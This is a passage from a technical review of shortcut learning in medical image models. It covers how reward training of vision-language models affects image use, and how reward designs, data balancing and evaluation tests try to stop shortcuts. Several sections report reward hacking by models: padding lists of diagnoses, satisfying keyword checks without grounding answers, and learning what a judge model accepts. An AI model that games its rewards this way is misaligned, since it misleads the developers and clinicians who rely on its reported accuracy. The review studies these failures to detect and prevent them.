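Without an image, the original model lost 22 points and the image-trained version lost only 4, but with a grey image both lost about 13. The smaller loss without an image therefore may not mean that the image-trained version barely needed the image. The original model may often have declined to answer when nothing was attached, and reward training may have taught it always to choose an option. One of the models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested refused every question about a finding when they removed the X-ray.

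The follow-up is not an independent replication either. It describes its shuffled images as the real ones cut into small patches and rearranged, yet its accuracies match the earlier ones for swapped images in all three versions. It probably reused the earlier runs, and one of the two descriptions must be wrong. Its results for no image are also hard to believe. For each version, the share of questions answered correctly only with the image equals the whole difference between accuracy with and without it. This is possible only if no version got any question right solely when the image was missing, yet the same versions got 13% to 17% right solely with the shuffled image. The follow-up confirms, using paired intervals, that neither reward-trained version was significantly more accurate than the original.

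### Recognising disease and naming it

A vision-language model uses a vision encoder to turn an image into numbers. The model can fail because the encoder misses the disease or because the language model doesn't turn those numbers into the right word. Jeddi and colleagues distinguished these failures using MedMNIST, a collection of small standardised medical images with twelve classification tasks. They froze each encoder and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on its output. If the probe classifies the images well, the encoder has captured the relevant differences, whether or not the full model uses them.

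They compared the original Qwen model with OctoMed, which had extensive supervised training on medical data, and with QoQ-Med, the reward-trained model of Dai and colleagues. The table gives the probe's accuracy followed by the accuracy of the model's own single answer:

| Task | Original | Supervised (OctoMed) | Reward-trained (QoQ-Med) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 96.2% / 13.2% | 96.2% / 76.0% | 96.9% / 14.0% |
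| Pathology slides | 89.1% / 26.5% | 93.4% / 64.5% | 88.5% / 34.1% |
| Retinal scans | 84.3% / 32.6% | 91.1% / 82.8% | 84.8% / 28.7% |
| Average of all twelve tasks | 70.3% / 24.1% | 74.1% / 45.2% | 71.5% / 25.4% |

The original encoder could already tell blood cells apart almost perfectly, but the model named them little better than chance. Supervised training closed much of that gap. Jeddi and colleagues conclude that reward training didn't consistently improve the encoder. That is fair, although the probe did better on nine of the twelve tasks, mostly by small margins. QoQ-Med and OctoMed were also trained on different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

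Jeddi and colleagues' other measure, success within K attempts, is usually written Pass@K. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A model that names the right disease in 5% of its attempts will almost always be wrong when it gives its single most likely answer, but it has a 56% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Reward training can make the correct answers more frequent, as it did in the controlled runs where Jeddi and colleagues trained on one task at a time.

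Supervised medical training helps when it comes first, because GRPO needs at least one correct reply in a group to learn from, as *GRASP* (2026) also points out. At a 5% success rate, only 34% of groups of eight contain one. If supervised training raises the rate to 30%, 94% do. Jeddi and colleagues followed this order, giving reward training on 8,000 PMC-VQA questions to OctoMed, a Qwen model that had already had supervised medical training. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 62.2% to 64.9%. The original Qwen model scored 56.5%, so supervised training supplied about two-thirds of the total improvement.

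The MedMNIST results from Jeddi and colleagues bear on image use, although the study did not swap or remove images. Within a task, every image comes with essentially the same question, and the test sets contain equal numbers of each class. A model using only the question therefore could not score above chance, and the gains in the controlled runs must have come from better use of the image.

### Larger and newer models

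Size alone doesn't make a model use the image. In the tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter medical model changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label, and 23.9% when the replacement had the same label. Its answers depended far more on the finding than those of the 119-billion-parameter model. Four of the eight systems used the image by this measure, but even they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

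*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Gurram used software to paint over lesions that experts had outlined, then asked the models whether the lesions were there. The models still reported them in 41% to 62% of the altered images. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, because two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images were altered, reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of such images. In colonoscopy, the physicians' readings suggested that the erasures had worked, but the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

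These studies don't compare the large models before and after reward training, so we can't tell from them whether it caused the problem. Gurram ran one such comparison on a 4-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised training on altered images. After a further 150 steps of GRPO, the model found more real lesions but also reported slightly more erased ones. Gurram interprets this as the model becoming more likely to say "yes" rather than better at telling real lesions from erased ones. A longer run might have given a different result.

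### When the question requires the image

Outside medicine, by contrast, some results suggest that reinforcement learning can improve visual perception. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning gave vision encoders stronger representations than supervised fine-tuning did. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly improved perception on a benchmark designed to separate perception from reasoning.

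Ye, Jiang and colleagues suggest how to reconcile these findings with the medical ones. They used GRPO to train a model on pictures of labelled points, with questions whose wording doesn't reveal the answer, such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Training raised accuracy on new, more crowded pictures from 42.5% to 87.5%, but accuracy fell to zero when they replaced the test pictures with grey ones. Adding a caption that answered the training question removed nearly two-thirds of the gain.

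That experiment used an ordinary reward for correct, well-formed answers. With the same kind of reward and ordinary geometry questions, models trained on grey images still made at least half the usual progress. Longer training on the real diagrams raised a 3-billion-parameter model's geometry accuracy from 17.5% to about 44%, but lowered its success at locating a named point in pairs of pictures from 45.5% to 41%.

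The training questions thus seem to matter more than reinforcement learning itself. Ye, Jiang and colleagues checked their questions before training by having the untrained model answer each one 16 times without the picture, and it was right 0.3% of the time. That check would have missed the problem with PMC-VQA. With a grey image, the original model scored 29% on it, little better than guessing, but the version trained with images later reached 48%. A developer would learn more by training a text-only model on the questions, as Asadi and colleagues did, and measuring how many new ones it gets right.

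## Changing rewards and training data to discourage shortcuts

A model rewarded only for the right diagnosis can learn any method that works on the training cases, including shortcuts. Some remedies also reward something else, such as drawing a box around the lesion or giving an answer that changes when the image does. Others keep the same reward but change the training cases so that shortcuts no longer lead to the right diagnosis. With either approach, the model may still learn to get the full reward without examining the lesion.

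### Drawing a box around the lesion

The usual measure of whether a box is in the right place is intersection over union (IoU). If B is the model's box and S is the region that an expert outlined, then

IoU = area(B ∩ S) / area(B ∪ S),

which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If a lesion fills 40 squares of a grid and a box fills 50, with 30 squares in common, the IoU is 30/60, or 0.5.

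Dai and colleagues included this measure when they trained QoQ-Med, which writes its reasoning, draws one or more boxes and then gives a diagnosis. The reward for a reply is

0.6 × accuracy + 0.2 × IoU + 0.2 × auxiliary,

where accuracy is the F1 score of the diagnoses and the auxiliary part covers format and thoroughness. The trained model's boxes had an IoU about ten times as high as those of other open models, and similar to that of OpenAI's o4-mini.

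A correct box shows that the model can find the lesion, but not that it based its diagnosis on the lesion. The reward compares the box with the outline and the diagnosis with the label, but no term links the diagnosis to the box. In the skin clinic, a model could draw an accurate box around every mole and still diagnose melanoma from the ink beside it. In one published QoQ-Med example, the model correctly noticed a pacemaker on a chest X-ray, which should have led to the answer "support device", but answered "no finding".

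The model may score well without locating the lesion, because photographs of moles usually have the mole in the middle. If a lesion fills a central square half as wide as the picture, a fixed central square 60% as wide as the picture has an IoU of 0.25/0.36, or 0.69. The formula also counts only the best of the model's boxes and doesn't penalize extra ones, so a model can improve its score by drawing several, much as Hua and colleagues' model padded its lists of diagnoses.

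Adding the terms together causes another problem when the model gets every diagnosis wrong. The box reward then provides some feedback where the diagnosis alone would provide none, but it can also reinforce the wrong diagnosis. Suppose all eight replies to a melanoma say "harmless", two have a box with an IoU of 0.5, and the other six miss the lesion. The rewards for the two groups differ by only 0.1, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the replies with better boxes each get an advantage of +1.73, exactly what two correct diagnoses among eight would get. Training then makes every word of those two replies more probable, including "harmless". Dai and colleagues' method strengthens this effect by giving extra weight to questions with low average rewards.

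### Evidence that counts only with a correct diagnosis

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *X-Ragent*, avoided this by multiplying instead of adding. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about chest X-rays with the help of tools. The model can enlarge part of the image, ask for help with the anatomy or look up the signs of a disease. Separate software measures the X-ray, for example by dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest, and passes the measurements to the model if the X-ray was taken from a suitable angle. The reward is

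format + correct × (1 + λₘ × consistency − λₜ × tool use).

Format is 0 for a well-formed reply and −1 for a malformed one. Correct is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, and consistency measures whether the reply interprets the relevant measurements properly. A wrong diagnosis makes the second term zero, so careful use of evidence cannot make up for it. The reward treats these measurements as the evidence and does not include boxes around lesions.

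The table shows accuracy on three sets of questions as Wang and colleagues added parts of the reward:

| Reward | ChestAgentBench | CheXbench | SLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.2% | 73.8% | 90.4% |
| Correctness and format | 69.4% | 75.3% | 91.2% |
| All parts, added | 69.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% |
| All parts, multiplied by correctness | 71.7% | 77.3% | 93.0% |

Multiplying did better each time, although the gain on SLAKE was just two of 114 questions. The 1.9-point gain on ChestAgentBench is about 48 of 2,500 questions, and some of that gain could be due to variation between training runs.

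When all the replies in a group are correct, their multiplied rewards differ only in the smaller terms, and GRPO enlarges those differences too, which a designer might not expect. If one of four correct replies uses a tool and the others do not, its advantage is −1.73 no matter how small the penalty for using tools. This teaches the model to stop using tools on questions it finds easy, which is reasonable. The trained model used tools less often on questions the original model had answered correctly (43.6% of the time, compared with 64.9% on the others).

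Like the box, a well-interpreted measurement may have had no influence on the diagnosis. A model could guess the diagnosis from the question and then describe the heart's width accurately. Wang and colleagues compared the finished system with a version that passed on measurements even from unsuitable X-rays. On the 613 unsuitable X-rays, the extra measurements made nine right answers wrong and three wrong answers right. Wang and colleagues present this as a benefit of withholding unsuitable measurements, but some of the 12 changes are probably noise. Whether the model was right also changed on 16 of the other 1,887 X-rays, for which both versions should have received the same information. The measurements seem to have had little influence on the answers. The tools as a whole had more, raising accuracy on ChestAgentBench from 67.4% to 71.7%.

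### A bonus for changing the answer

A more direct approach is to pay the model for giving a different answer when it gets a different image. Zafar and colleagues did this with CORAL, a version of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had tested before. For each training question, they searched for the most similar image with a different recorded answer, and used it as a replacement. The reward is

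correct + 0.5 × changed,

where "changed" is 1 if the model's answer to the real image differs from its answer to the replacement, and 0 otherwise.

A wrong answer can earn this bonus. Suppose the clinic pairs a photograph of a melanoma with a very similar one of a harmless mole, and each serves as the other's replacement. A model that diagnoses both correctly earns 1.5 for each, or 3 in total. One that always answers "harmless" earns 0 for the melanoma and 1 for the mole. One that gets both wrong earns 0.5 for each, so its total is also 1. Zafar and colleagues suggest increasing the weight of the bonus in future work, but with any weight above 0.5, the model that is always wrong would earn more than the one that is right half the time. Giving the bonus only for correct answers, as in X-Ragent, would remove this problem.

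The choice of replacement images could also cause problems. The search requires that the two recorded answers differ, but not that they answer the same question. If the first question is "Is there a pneumothorax?" and the answer recorded for the second image is "left lung", the second patient may have a pneumothorax too. The model would then earn the bonus for changing an answer that should have stayed the same.

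Zafar and colleagues tested CORAL on the same 400 questions as the earlier models:

| Version | Real image | Shuffled image | No image | Same answer after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
| Image-trained | 58.8% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 69.8% |

CORAL was 6.7 points more accurate than the original model (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5). But it also kept its answer much more often when the images were shuffled. A bonus for changing answers would be expected to have the opposite effect, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the result as unfavourable. The bonus applied to similar images of other cases, so it did not directly train the model to react to shuffled images, but a model that relied more on the image should still have been affected by the shuffling.

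The CORAL paper and the group's March study, *Beyond Accuracy*, define "image sensitivity" in opposite ways. In March it meant the share of answers that changed, and in the CORAL paper it means the share that stayed the same, so the original model's 48.2% in March and 51.8% here describe the same behaviour. The papers give matching figures for the older models, but their descriptions differ on whether the images were swapped or cut up and rearranged, so it is unclear which kind of change CORAL resisted.

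Zafar and colleagues also report that visual hallucination, which they define as the share of questions a model gets right with the shuffled image and wrong with the real one, fell from 14% to 6% (from 56 questions to 24). Much of this probably happened because CORAL changed its answers less often in general, since the number of questions it got right only with the real image also fell, from 107 to 90. CORAL still shows some sign of better image use. In the cases where shuffling affected correctness, it was right with the real image 79% of the time, up from 66%. The gap between accuracy with real and shuffled images also widened, from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but the interval for that change includes zero.

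The bonus may not have caused the accuracy gain. CORAL was trained on questions from three of the four benchmarks in the test, and its largest gain, 15 points, was on PMC-VQA, which supplied 2,000 of its 5,778 training pairs. Accuracy without images also rose by 16 points. A fair test would include a second copy trained on the same questions without the bonus, but the comparison had no such model.

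### Penalties for the form of a reply

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, dealt with a simpler kind of cheating in written medical exam questions. Their models had to reason in one marked section and answer in another. Some replies put only the answer in the reasoning section. For a patient with itchy, watery eyes, one reply's entire reasoning was that the most appropriate treatment was ketotifen eye drops. Other replies put the reasoning outside its section. The reward combines correctness with a penalty for each:

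correctness − 0.5 × answer leak − 0.3 × misplaced text.

Software detects a leak by measuring how similar the reasoning is to phrases such as "the correct answer is". A similarity of 0.8 reduces the reward by 0.4, so a correct reply with that similarity earns 0.6. The other penalty applies when a reply has too many words before the reasoning section.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 from the same exam and 200 from another collection. The table shows the share of replies with either fault:

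| Model | Same exam, without penalties | Same exam, with penalties | Other collection, without penalties | Other collection, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23% | 5% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama | 11% | 6% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties worked well for Qwen, but for Llama the benefit did not carry over to the second collection, where accuracy also fell from 20% to 15%. The test used the same checks as the reward, so a model could do well on it by avoiding the listed phrases. Tarek and Beheshti also asked 15 people to compare replies from the penalised Llama and the untrained model. The raters preferred the penalised Llama more than five times as often, but that preference could have come from the rest of the training.

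These penalties make a tidy explanation necessary for the full reward, and a model that relies on ink can write one as easily as a model that examines the lesion. A designer might therefore add a check that the explanation mentions what is in the image. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tried this outside medicine. Their models received an image with a question and had to answer if the request was harmless and refuse if it was risky. The first reward scored only the form of the reply and favoured refusals. The second also looked for keywords from the reference answer. The third added a search for keywords describing the image and a penalty for invented details. A much larger model then judged how many of the trained models' replies were reward hacking:

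| Model size (parameters) | Form only | Answer keywords | Answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

At every model size, checking the answer helped and adding the image keywords made results somewhat worse. On ambiguous requests, the smallest model's rate was 36.7% with image keywords and 30.6% without. Yao and colleagues attribute the worse results to the keyword search, which a model can satisfy by naming objects without basing its answer on them. In the skin clinic, a similar check would reward the words "irregular border" whether or not the border was irregular.

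Yao and colleagues conclude that evidence rewards help when the verifier is reliable. In a separate experiment with questions about charts, a language-model judge checked the visual evidence, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. But this experiment changed the task as well as the verifier, so it does not isolate the verifier's effect. The same large model was also the judge in both training and the final evaluation. Part of the small improvement could therefore come from the trained model learning what that judge accepts.

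### Questions that cannot be answered without looking

These rewards are all meant to detect whether a reply uses the image well. Ye and colleagues, who worked with geometry and pictures of labelled points, changed the questions instead of the reward. Each reply earned half a point for a correct answer and half for the right format.

They first measured how much a model learns from ordinary geometry questions when it cannot see the diagrams. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model in four ways and tested every version with the real diagrams:

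| Shown during training | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of the gain with real diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 100% |
| Written description | 17.1 | 72% |
| No image | 13.7 | 57% |
| Grey rectangle | 12.5 | 52% |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share with grey rectangles was 78%. These models did use the diagrams in the test, because every version gained less than five points without them. But much of the improvement did not come from training on diagrams. A developer who sees accuracy rise after training on medical images could easily overestimate how much the images contributed.

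Ye and colleagues then built pictures in pairs. In one pair, the lowest point, K8, is at (−1, −1) in the first picture and (6, −1) in the second, and everything else is the same. The question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, so the right answer changes from −1 to 6. In other pairs, a different point becomes the lowest, or the picture changes in a way that should not affect the answer. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer to both, so it can get at most one right when the correct answers differ. This achieves what CORAL's bonus was meant to do, without rewarding wrong answers for being different.

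The training set had 2,880 questions about pictures with 8 or 12 points. On new pictures with 20 points, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 42.5% to 74.0% in the first 30 training steps and reached the 87.5% described earlier after 100. Training on grey rectangles instead of real pictures now brought almost no improvement. Across four repetitions with different random seeds, the version trained on real pictures scored an average of 35 percentage points higher after 30 steps than the version trained on grey rectangles. The model also got better at reading the coordinates of a point named in the question, which it had never practised. Ye and colleagues had frozen the vision encoder, so the language model must have learned to make better use of the same visual information.

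The reward barely reflected this progress. It was above 97% of its maximum by step 13, while accuracy on the more crowded pictures kept rising until about step 75. A developer who stopped training when the reward levelled off would have lost much of the benefit.

Training only on such questions made the model worse at other things. Ye and colleagues mixed them with ordinary questions about images and trained one model on each mixture for 30 steps:

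| Share of constructed questions | Gain in finding the right point (points) | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 54.8% |
| One-third | 27.5 | 51.9% |
| All | 33.0 | 41.9% |

A one-third share gave most of the benefit without lowering accuracy on the ordinary questions below the untrained model's 50.9%.

This is the most convincing of the reward-training remedies, but the furthest from medicine. A program can move a point and compute exactly how the answer changes, but nobody can turn a melanoma into a mole and photograph the same patient again. Software can erase a lesion from an image, as Gurram's did, but a model might learn to recognise traces of the editing. The clinic could instead pair each photograph of a melanoma with one of a different patient's mole, similar in size and on the same part of the body, with ink in both photographs or in neither. The ink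 would then not help the model tell the two apart, though the patients would still differ in unmatched ways.

### Balancing the training cases

Matching is one way of breaking the link between a shortcut and the disease. Another is to count some cases more than others. In the clinic with ink, 13.5% of all the photographs show it. The developers can give each group a weight that brings both melanomas and harmless lesions to that figure:

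| Group | Photographs | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ink | 90 | 0.15 | 13.5 |
| Melanoma without ink | 10 | 8.65 | 86.5 |
| Harmless with ink | 45 | 2.70 | 121.5 |
| Harmless without ink | 855 | 0.91 | 778.5 |

After the weighting, the prevalence of melanoma is still 10% overall, and it is now the same in cases with and without ink. Under the 1/0 reward, the classifier that follows the ink classifies 792 of every 1,000 weighted cases correctly, and the one that examines the lesion classifies 935 correctly. Before the weighting, the classifier that follows the ink was correct more often, in 945 cases per 1,000 compared with 935.

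With GRPO, the developers should apply the weights by showing higher-weighted cases more often or by multiplying the advantages. Multiplying the rewards would have no effect, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which cancels the multiplication. Weighting also adds no new information. Ten unmarked melanomas now supply most of the weight for the disease, so a large network is more likely to memorise them.

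Müller and Berens tested balancing by repeating cases from the rarer combinations of disease and confounder (the feature that could serve as a shortcut). They also tested feature disentanglement, which divides the network's internal description of an image into two parts. One part has to predict the disease, and the other has to predict the confounder, such as the patient's sex. An extra term in the loss penalises statistical dependence between the parts, so that information about the confounder stays out of the part used for diagnosis. The loss is

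average prediction loss + λ × dependence,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Combining balancing with disentanglement worked better than balancing alone, at a similar computing cost.

Distance correlation, one of the dependence measures that Müller and Berens used, is zero only when the two parts are independent. Another, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the distributions of the two parts. It would be zero even if they were exact copies of each other, so a low value does not guarantee independence. Disentanglement can also remove useful information if the confounder has a real effect on the disease.

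Both methods need a label for the confounder in every training case, but not for new patients. A developer could balance or disentangle the data used to train a vision encoder before applying reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning could bring the shortcut back if its training cases were still unbalanced.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Kina and Petersen left the trained network as it was and corrected its probabilities. They reasoned that a classifier that has learned a shortcut is using a different starting probability for each group. In the clinic with ink, a lesion has a 67% chance of being melanoma if there is ink beside it and a 1.2% chance if there isn't, before anyone considers how it looks. The correction replaces both with a common figure. In terms of odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, it is

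new odds = old odds × (common starting odds / group's starting odds).

A common starting probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9. Before the correction, the starting odds of melanoma are 2 for lesions marked with ink and 10/855 for unmarked ones, so the correction divides the odds by 18 for marked lesions and multiplies them by 9.5 for unmarked ones. For a suspicious-looking lesion, the chance of melanoma was 97% with ink and 16% without. After the correction, it is 64% either way, which is the right figure for a clinic where nobody uses ink.

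Kina and Petersen fitted a more flexible correction of this kind to their pneumothorax classifier, separately for X-rays with and without a chest drain. The AUROC was then 0.73 both where the drain pointed to the wrong answer, up from 0.23, and where it pointed to the right one, down from 0.995. It fell in the second group because the classifier no longer used the drain. The paper incorrectly describes both changes as rises. The test set had only 100 images, so these figures are approximate.

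The correction did better here than retraining the network's last layer on a small balanced set, which gave AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.81 on the two kinds of case. With MedImageInsight, a frozen foundation model, a different method worked slightly better than the correction. It adds a penalty during training if patients with the same diagnosis have different average scores with and without a drain. Its AUROCs were 0.89 where the drain was misleading and 0.77 where it was helpful, compared with 0.90 and 0.73 for the correction.

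To use the correction, a hospital has to know whether each new patient has a drain, which a radiographer could record. It also needs a classifier whose probabilities still separate more suspicious cases from less suspicious ones. The rewards for accurate confidence help preserve this difference, which the 1/0 reward tends to erase.

### Learning from a teacher with cleaner data

Labelling every case for every possible shortcut is often impractical. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, needed only a small set of carefully chosen cases without the shortcut. They trained one network, the teacher, on this set. They then trained a second network, the student, on the full, biased dataset, with an extra penalty when its predictions differed from the teacher's.

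Boland and colleagues applied the penalty at several layers of the network as well as to its final answer, because they found that different shortcuts, such as a mark in one place or a slight change across the whole image, affect different layers. They attached a small classifier to each of these layers to produce a diagnosis. In tests on chest X-rays, skin images and artificial brain scans, they report that the student often did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data, including on images from other sources. Distilling at the intermediate layers worked better than using the final answers alone. The teacher could also be smaller than the student, which helps because a large teacher would overfit its small training set.

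GRPO already penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, so a developer could try using a teacher trained on clean cases as the reference. This would discourage answers to which the teacher assigns a low probability, although a large enough reward for following the ink could still outweigh the penalty.

A developer still has to choose the teacher's cases and can exclude only the shortcuts they know about, but that knowledge can be general. If they suspect that scans from two hospitals differ, without knowing how, they can choose cases so that the disease is equally common at both. Features that identify the hospital then no longer predict the diagnosis in the teacher's data, whether they come from a metal token, the scanner or something nobody has noticed.

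## Testing what a trained classifier relies on

After trying any of these remedies, a developer still has to check whether the classifier relies on the lesion. A high reward on the training cases doesn't show that it does, because a classifier that relies on the ink also earns one. Most of the checks need only stored images, and the first ones take little effort.

### Splitting the data

The test cases must come from patients whose data were not used to train the classifier. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used 3,064 brain-scan slices from only 233 patients, about 13 each. If they had assigned 80% of the slices to training at random, almost every test slice would have come from a patient who also had slices in the training set, and a network could have scored well by recognising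 the patient. They therefore kept all of a patient's slices in the same set. A skin clinic needs the same rule because one patient may have images of many moles.

Duplicate images can also inflate a classifier's score, as can choosing the decision threshold on the test cases, because the threshold is then fitted to those particular cases. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) merged 71 duplicate images in a mammography collection before splitting it by patient, and set the threshold on separate validation cases.

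Splitting by patient does not control for features that many patients share. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work on the same brain scans, which found that a network could predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. One reason was how people had selected the slices, which affects every patient in the collection. A stricter split holds back all the data from one hospital, and a developer with data from several hospitals can hold back each one in turn.

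### How many melanomas a test needs

Suppose the classifier finds all 100 melanomas in the test set. A classifier that misses 3% of melanomas would do this about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048), so the perfect result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. In general, after n cases with no misses, the highest plausible miss rate m satisfies

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives roughly 3/n. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 melanomas without a miss. At the clinic's prevalence of 10% that means photographing 3,000 lesions, and at a prevalence of 1% it means 30,000.

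A test set needs enough independent diseased cases. Ten photographs of one melanoma provide little more information than one photograph, so Jaheen resampled patients instead of images when calculating confidence intervals. Each subgroup also needs enough independent diseased cases, so a test set that is large enough overall can be far too small for the patients a developer is most worried about.

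### Testing at another hospital

The developer freezes the classifier and its threshold before external validation. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) trained networks on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on three other collections, two American and one Spanish.

A drop in performance at the new hospital may mean that the classifier relies on a shortcut, but it could have other causes. The patients may be harder to diagnose, the scanners may differ, or the hospital may record diagnoses by different rules. The developer has to check these possibilities before attributing the drop to a shortcut.

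Good performance at a second clinic is just as ambiguous, because both clinics may have the same habits. Suppose surgeons at the second clinic also mark 90% of melanomas and 5% of harmless lesions. A classifier that follows the ink then has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity at both clinics, so external validation does not reveal the problem. Adding more clinics with the same habit would not help. Developers should deliberately include at least one test hospital with a different routine, such as a clinic that photographs lesions before anyone draws on the skin. Müller and Berens describe a harsher test, in which the link between the cue and the disease is reversed in the test data.

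### Results with and without the cue

If the developers suspect the ink, they can break down the results they already have. With 90 of the 100 melanomas and 45 of the 900 harmless lesions marked, the four rules for excision from the earlier example would give these results:

| Rule for excision | Sensitivity, all | Sensitivity with ink | Sensitivity without ink | Specificity with ink | Specificity without ink |
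|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Suspicious-looking | 80% | 80% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Both | 72% | 80% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Either | 98% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 95% |

The rule that uses only the ink has a respectable overall sensitivity but detects none of the unmarked melanomas. The specificity columns are also necessary, because a developer who checked only sensitivity might accept the "either" rule, which detects 80% of unmarked melanomas but leads to the excision of every harmless lesion with ink beside it.

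The clinic also already has a small version of Müller and Berens's reversed test in the 55 photographs where the ink points to the wrong answer. Following the ink gets none of them right, while using only the lesion's appearance gets about 51 right.

If a classifier finds none of ten unmarked melanomas, that is enough to show that it detects them poorly, since the result would be very unlikely if its true sensitivity were above 26%. But a classifier that finds all ten could still miss a quarter of unmarked melanomas in general, so the clinic would need to collect more cases to show that it detects them reliably.

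A gap between the groups may also have a cause other than the ink. Surgeons may mark the most obvious melanomas, which any classifier would find more easily. Jaheen had this problem when he compared dense breasts, whose white tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, with less dense ones. His classifiers had an AUROC of 0.755 in dense breasts and 0.820 in the others. But 59% of the images of cancer in dense breasts showed calcifications, tiny specks that are often hard to locate, compared with 32% in the others. The clinic should therefore compare marked and unmarked melanomas of similar thickness and size.

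### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Evaluators can break results down by subgroup only if someone has recorded the subgroups. Otherwise, the average can hide a serious weakness in one of them, a problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification. They compared three ways of finding such subgroups.

In the first approach, an expert lists the important subtypes in advance and labels them in the test set. A network for detecting hip fractures had an overall sensitivity of 98.1% on 643 fractures, but 91.1% for fractures of the femoral neck labelled "cervical" and 90.0% for subtle fractures. These rates imply that the 81 cervical fractures, 13% of the total, accounted for about seven of the 12 misses. However, experts can label only the subtypes they think of.

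The second way is to have a clinician look through the classifier's errors for a pattern. A radiologist noticed the missing chest drains in the pneumothorax example this way. It takes less labelling, but it depends on the reviewer spotting the pattern, and they may overlook a rare group with only two or three errors.

The third method is to have a program cluster the cases and compare error rates between clusters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features. In the high-error cluster, 17% of patients had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person looking at a sample from each would probably have spotted the difference. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of images in the high-error cluster and 26% in the low-error one, although the network's AUROC for images with hardware was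 0.98, well above its overall 0.91.

Halimi and colleagues suggest that clustering by internal features can fail because training encourages a network to discard differences in image quality, even when those differences cause its errors. They clustered the images themselves instead. A Fourier transform splits an image into coarse patterns and fine detail, and their method groups images with a similar balance between the two. AUROC varied more between these clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and disease prevalence, sometimes almost twice as much. The clusters can help find images worth inspecting, but they don't identify the cause of the variation. Images that fitted no cluster usually had a lower AUROC than the rest. In a few cases it was higher, as one might expect from small groups.

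A classifier can also score poorly on a subgroup because the subgroup was labeled inconsistently. On the bone X-rays, the AUROC for degenerative joint disease was 0.76, but the original labels had marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal.

### Changing one thing in the image

Comparing groups of patients always leaves some doubt about how else they differ. A counterfactual test avoids this by changing one part of an image and giving the classifier both versions. For the ink there are three useful edits: remove it from marked melanomas, add it to unmarked harmless lesions, and hide the lesion while leaving the ink in place. The four rules would change this share of their answers:

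| Rule for excision | Ink removed from melanomas | Ink added to harmless lesions | Lesion hidden in marked melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Suspicious-looking | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Either | 20% | 95% | 0% |

No single edit is enough to test a classifier. Hiding the lesion has the same effect on the "both" rule as on the rule that ignores ink, so a developer who ran only that test would approve a classifier that misses every unmarked melanoma. Adding ink barely affects the "both" rule either, and only removing ink exposes the problem. For the "either" rule, adding ink is the informative edit.

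The developer should record the classifier's probability as well as its answer. For a suspicious-looking lesion, an accurate probability falls from 97% to 16% when the ink is removed. Both figures are above the threshold under the 20-to-1 reward table, so the answer is "excise" either way, and only the probabilities show how heavily the classifier relies on ink.

Software can now edit medical images convincingly to test what a classifier relies on. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses an image generator to remove or add a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker on a chest X-ray, and a mask to confine the change to that part of the image. *RoentMod* (2025) adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray, which can expose a classifier that treats one disease as evidence of another because the two often occur together.

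### Traces left by editing

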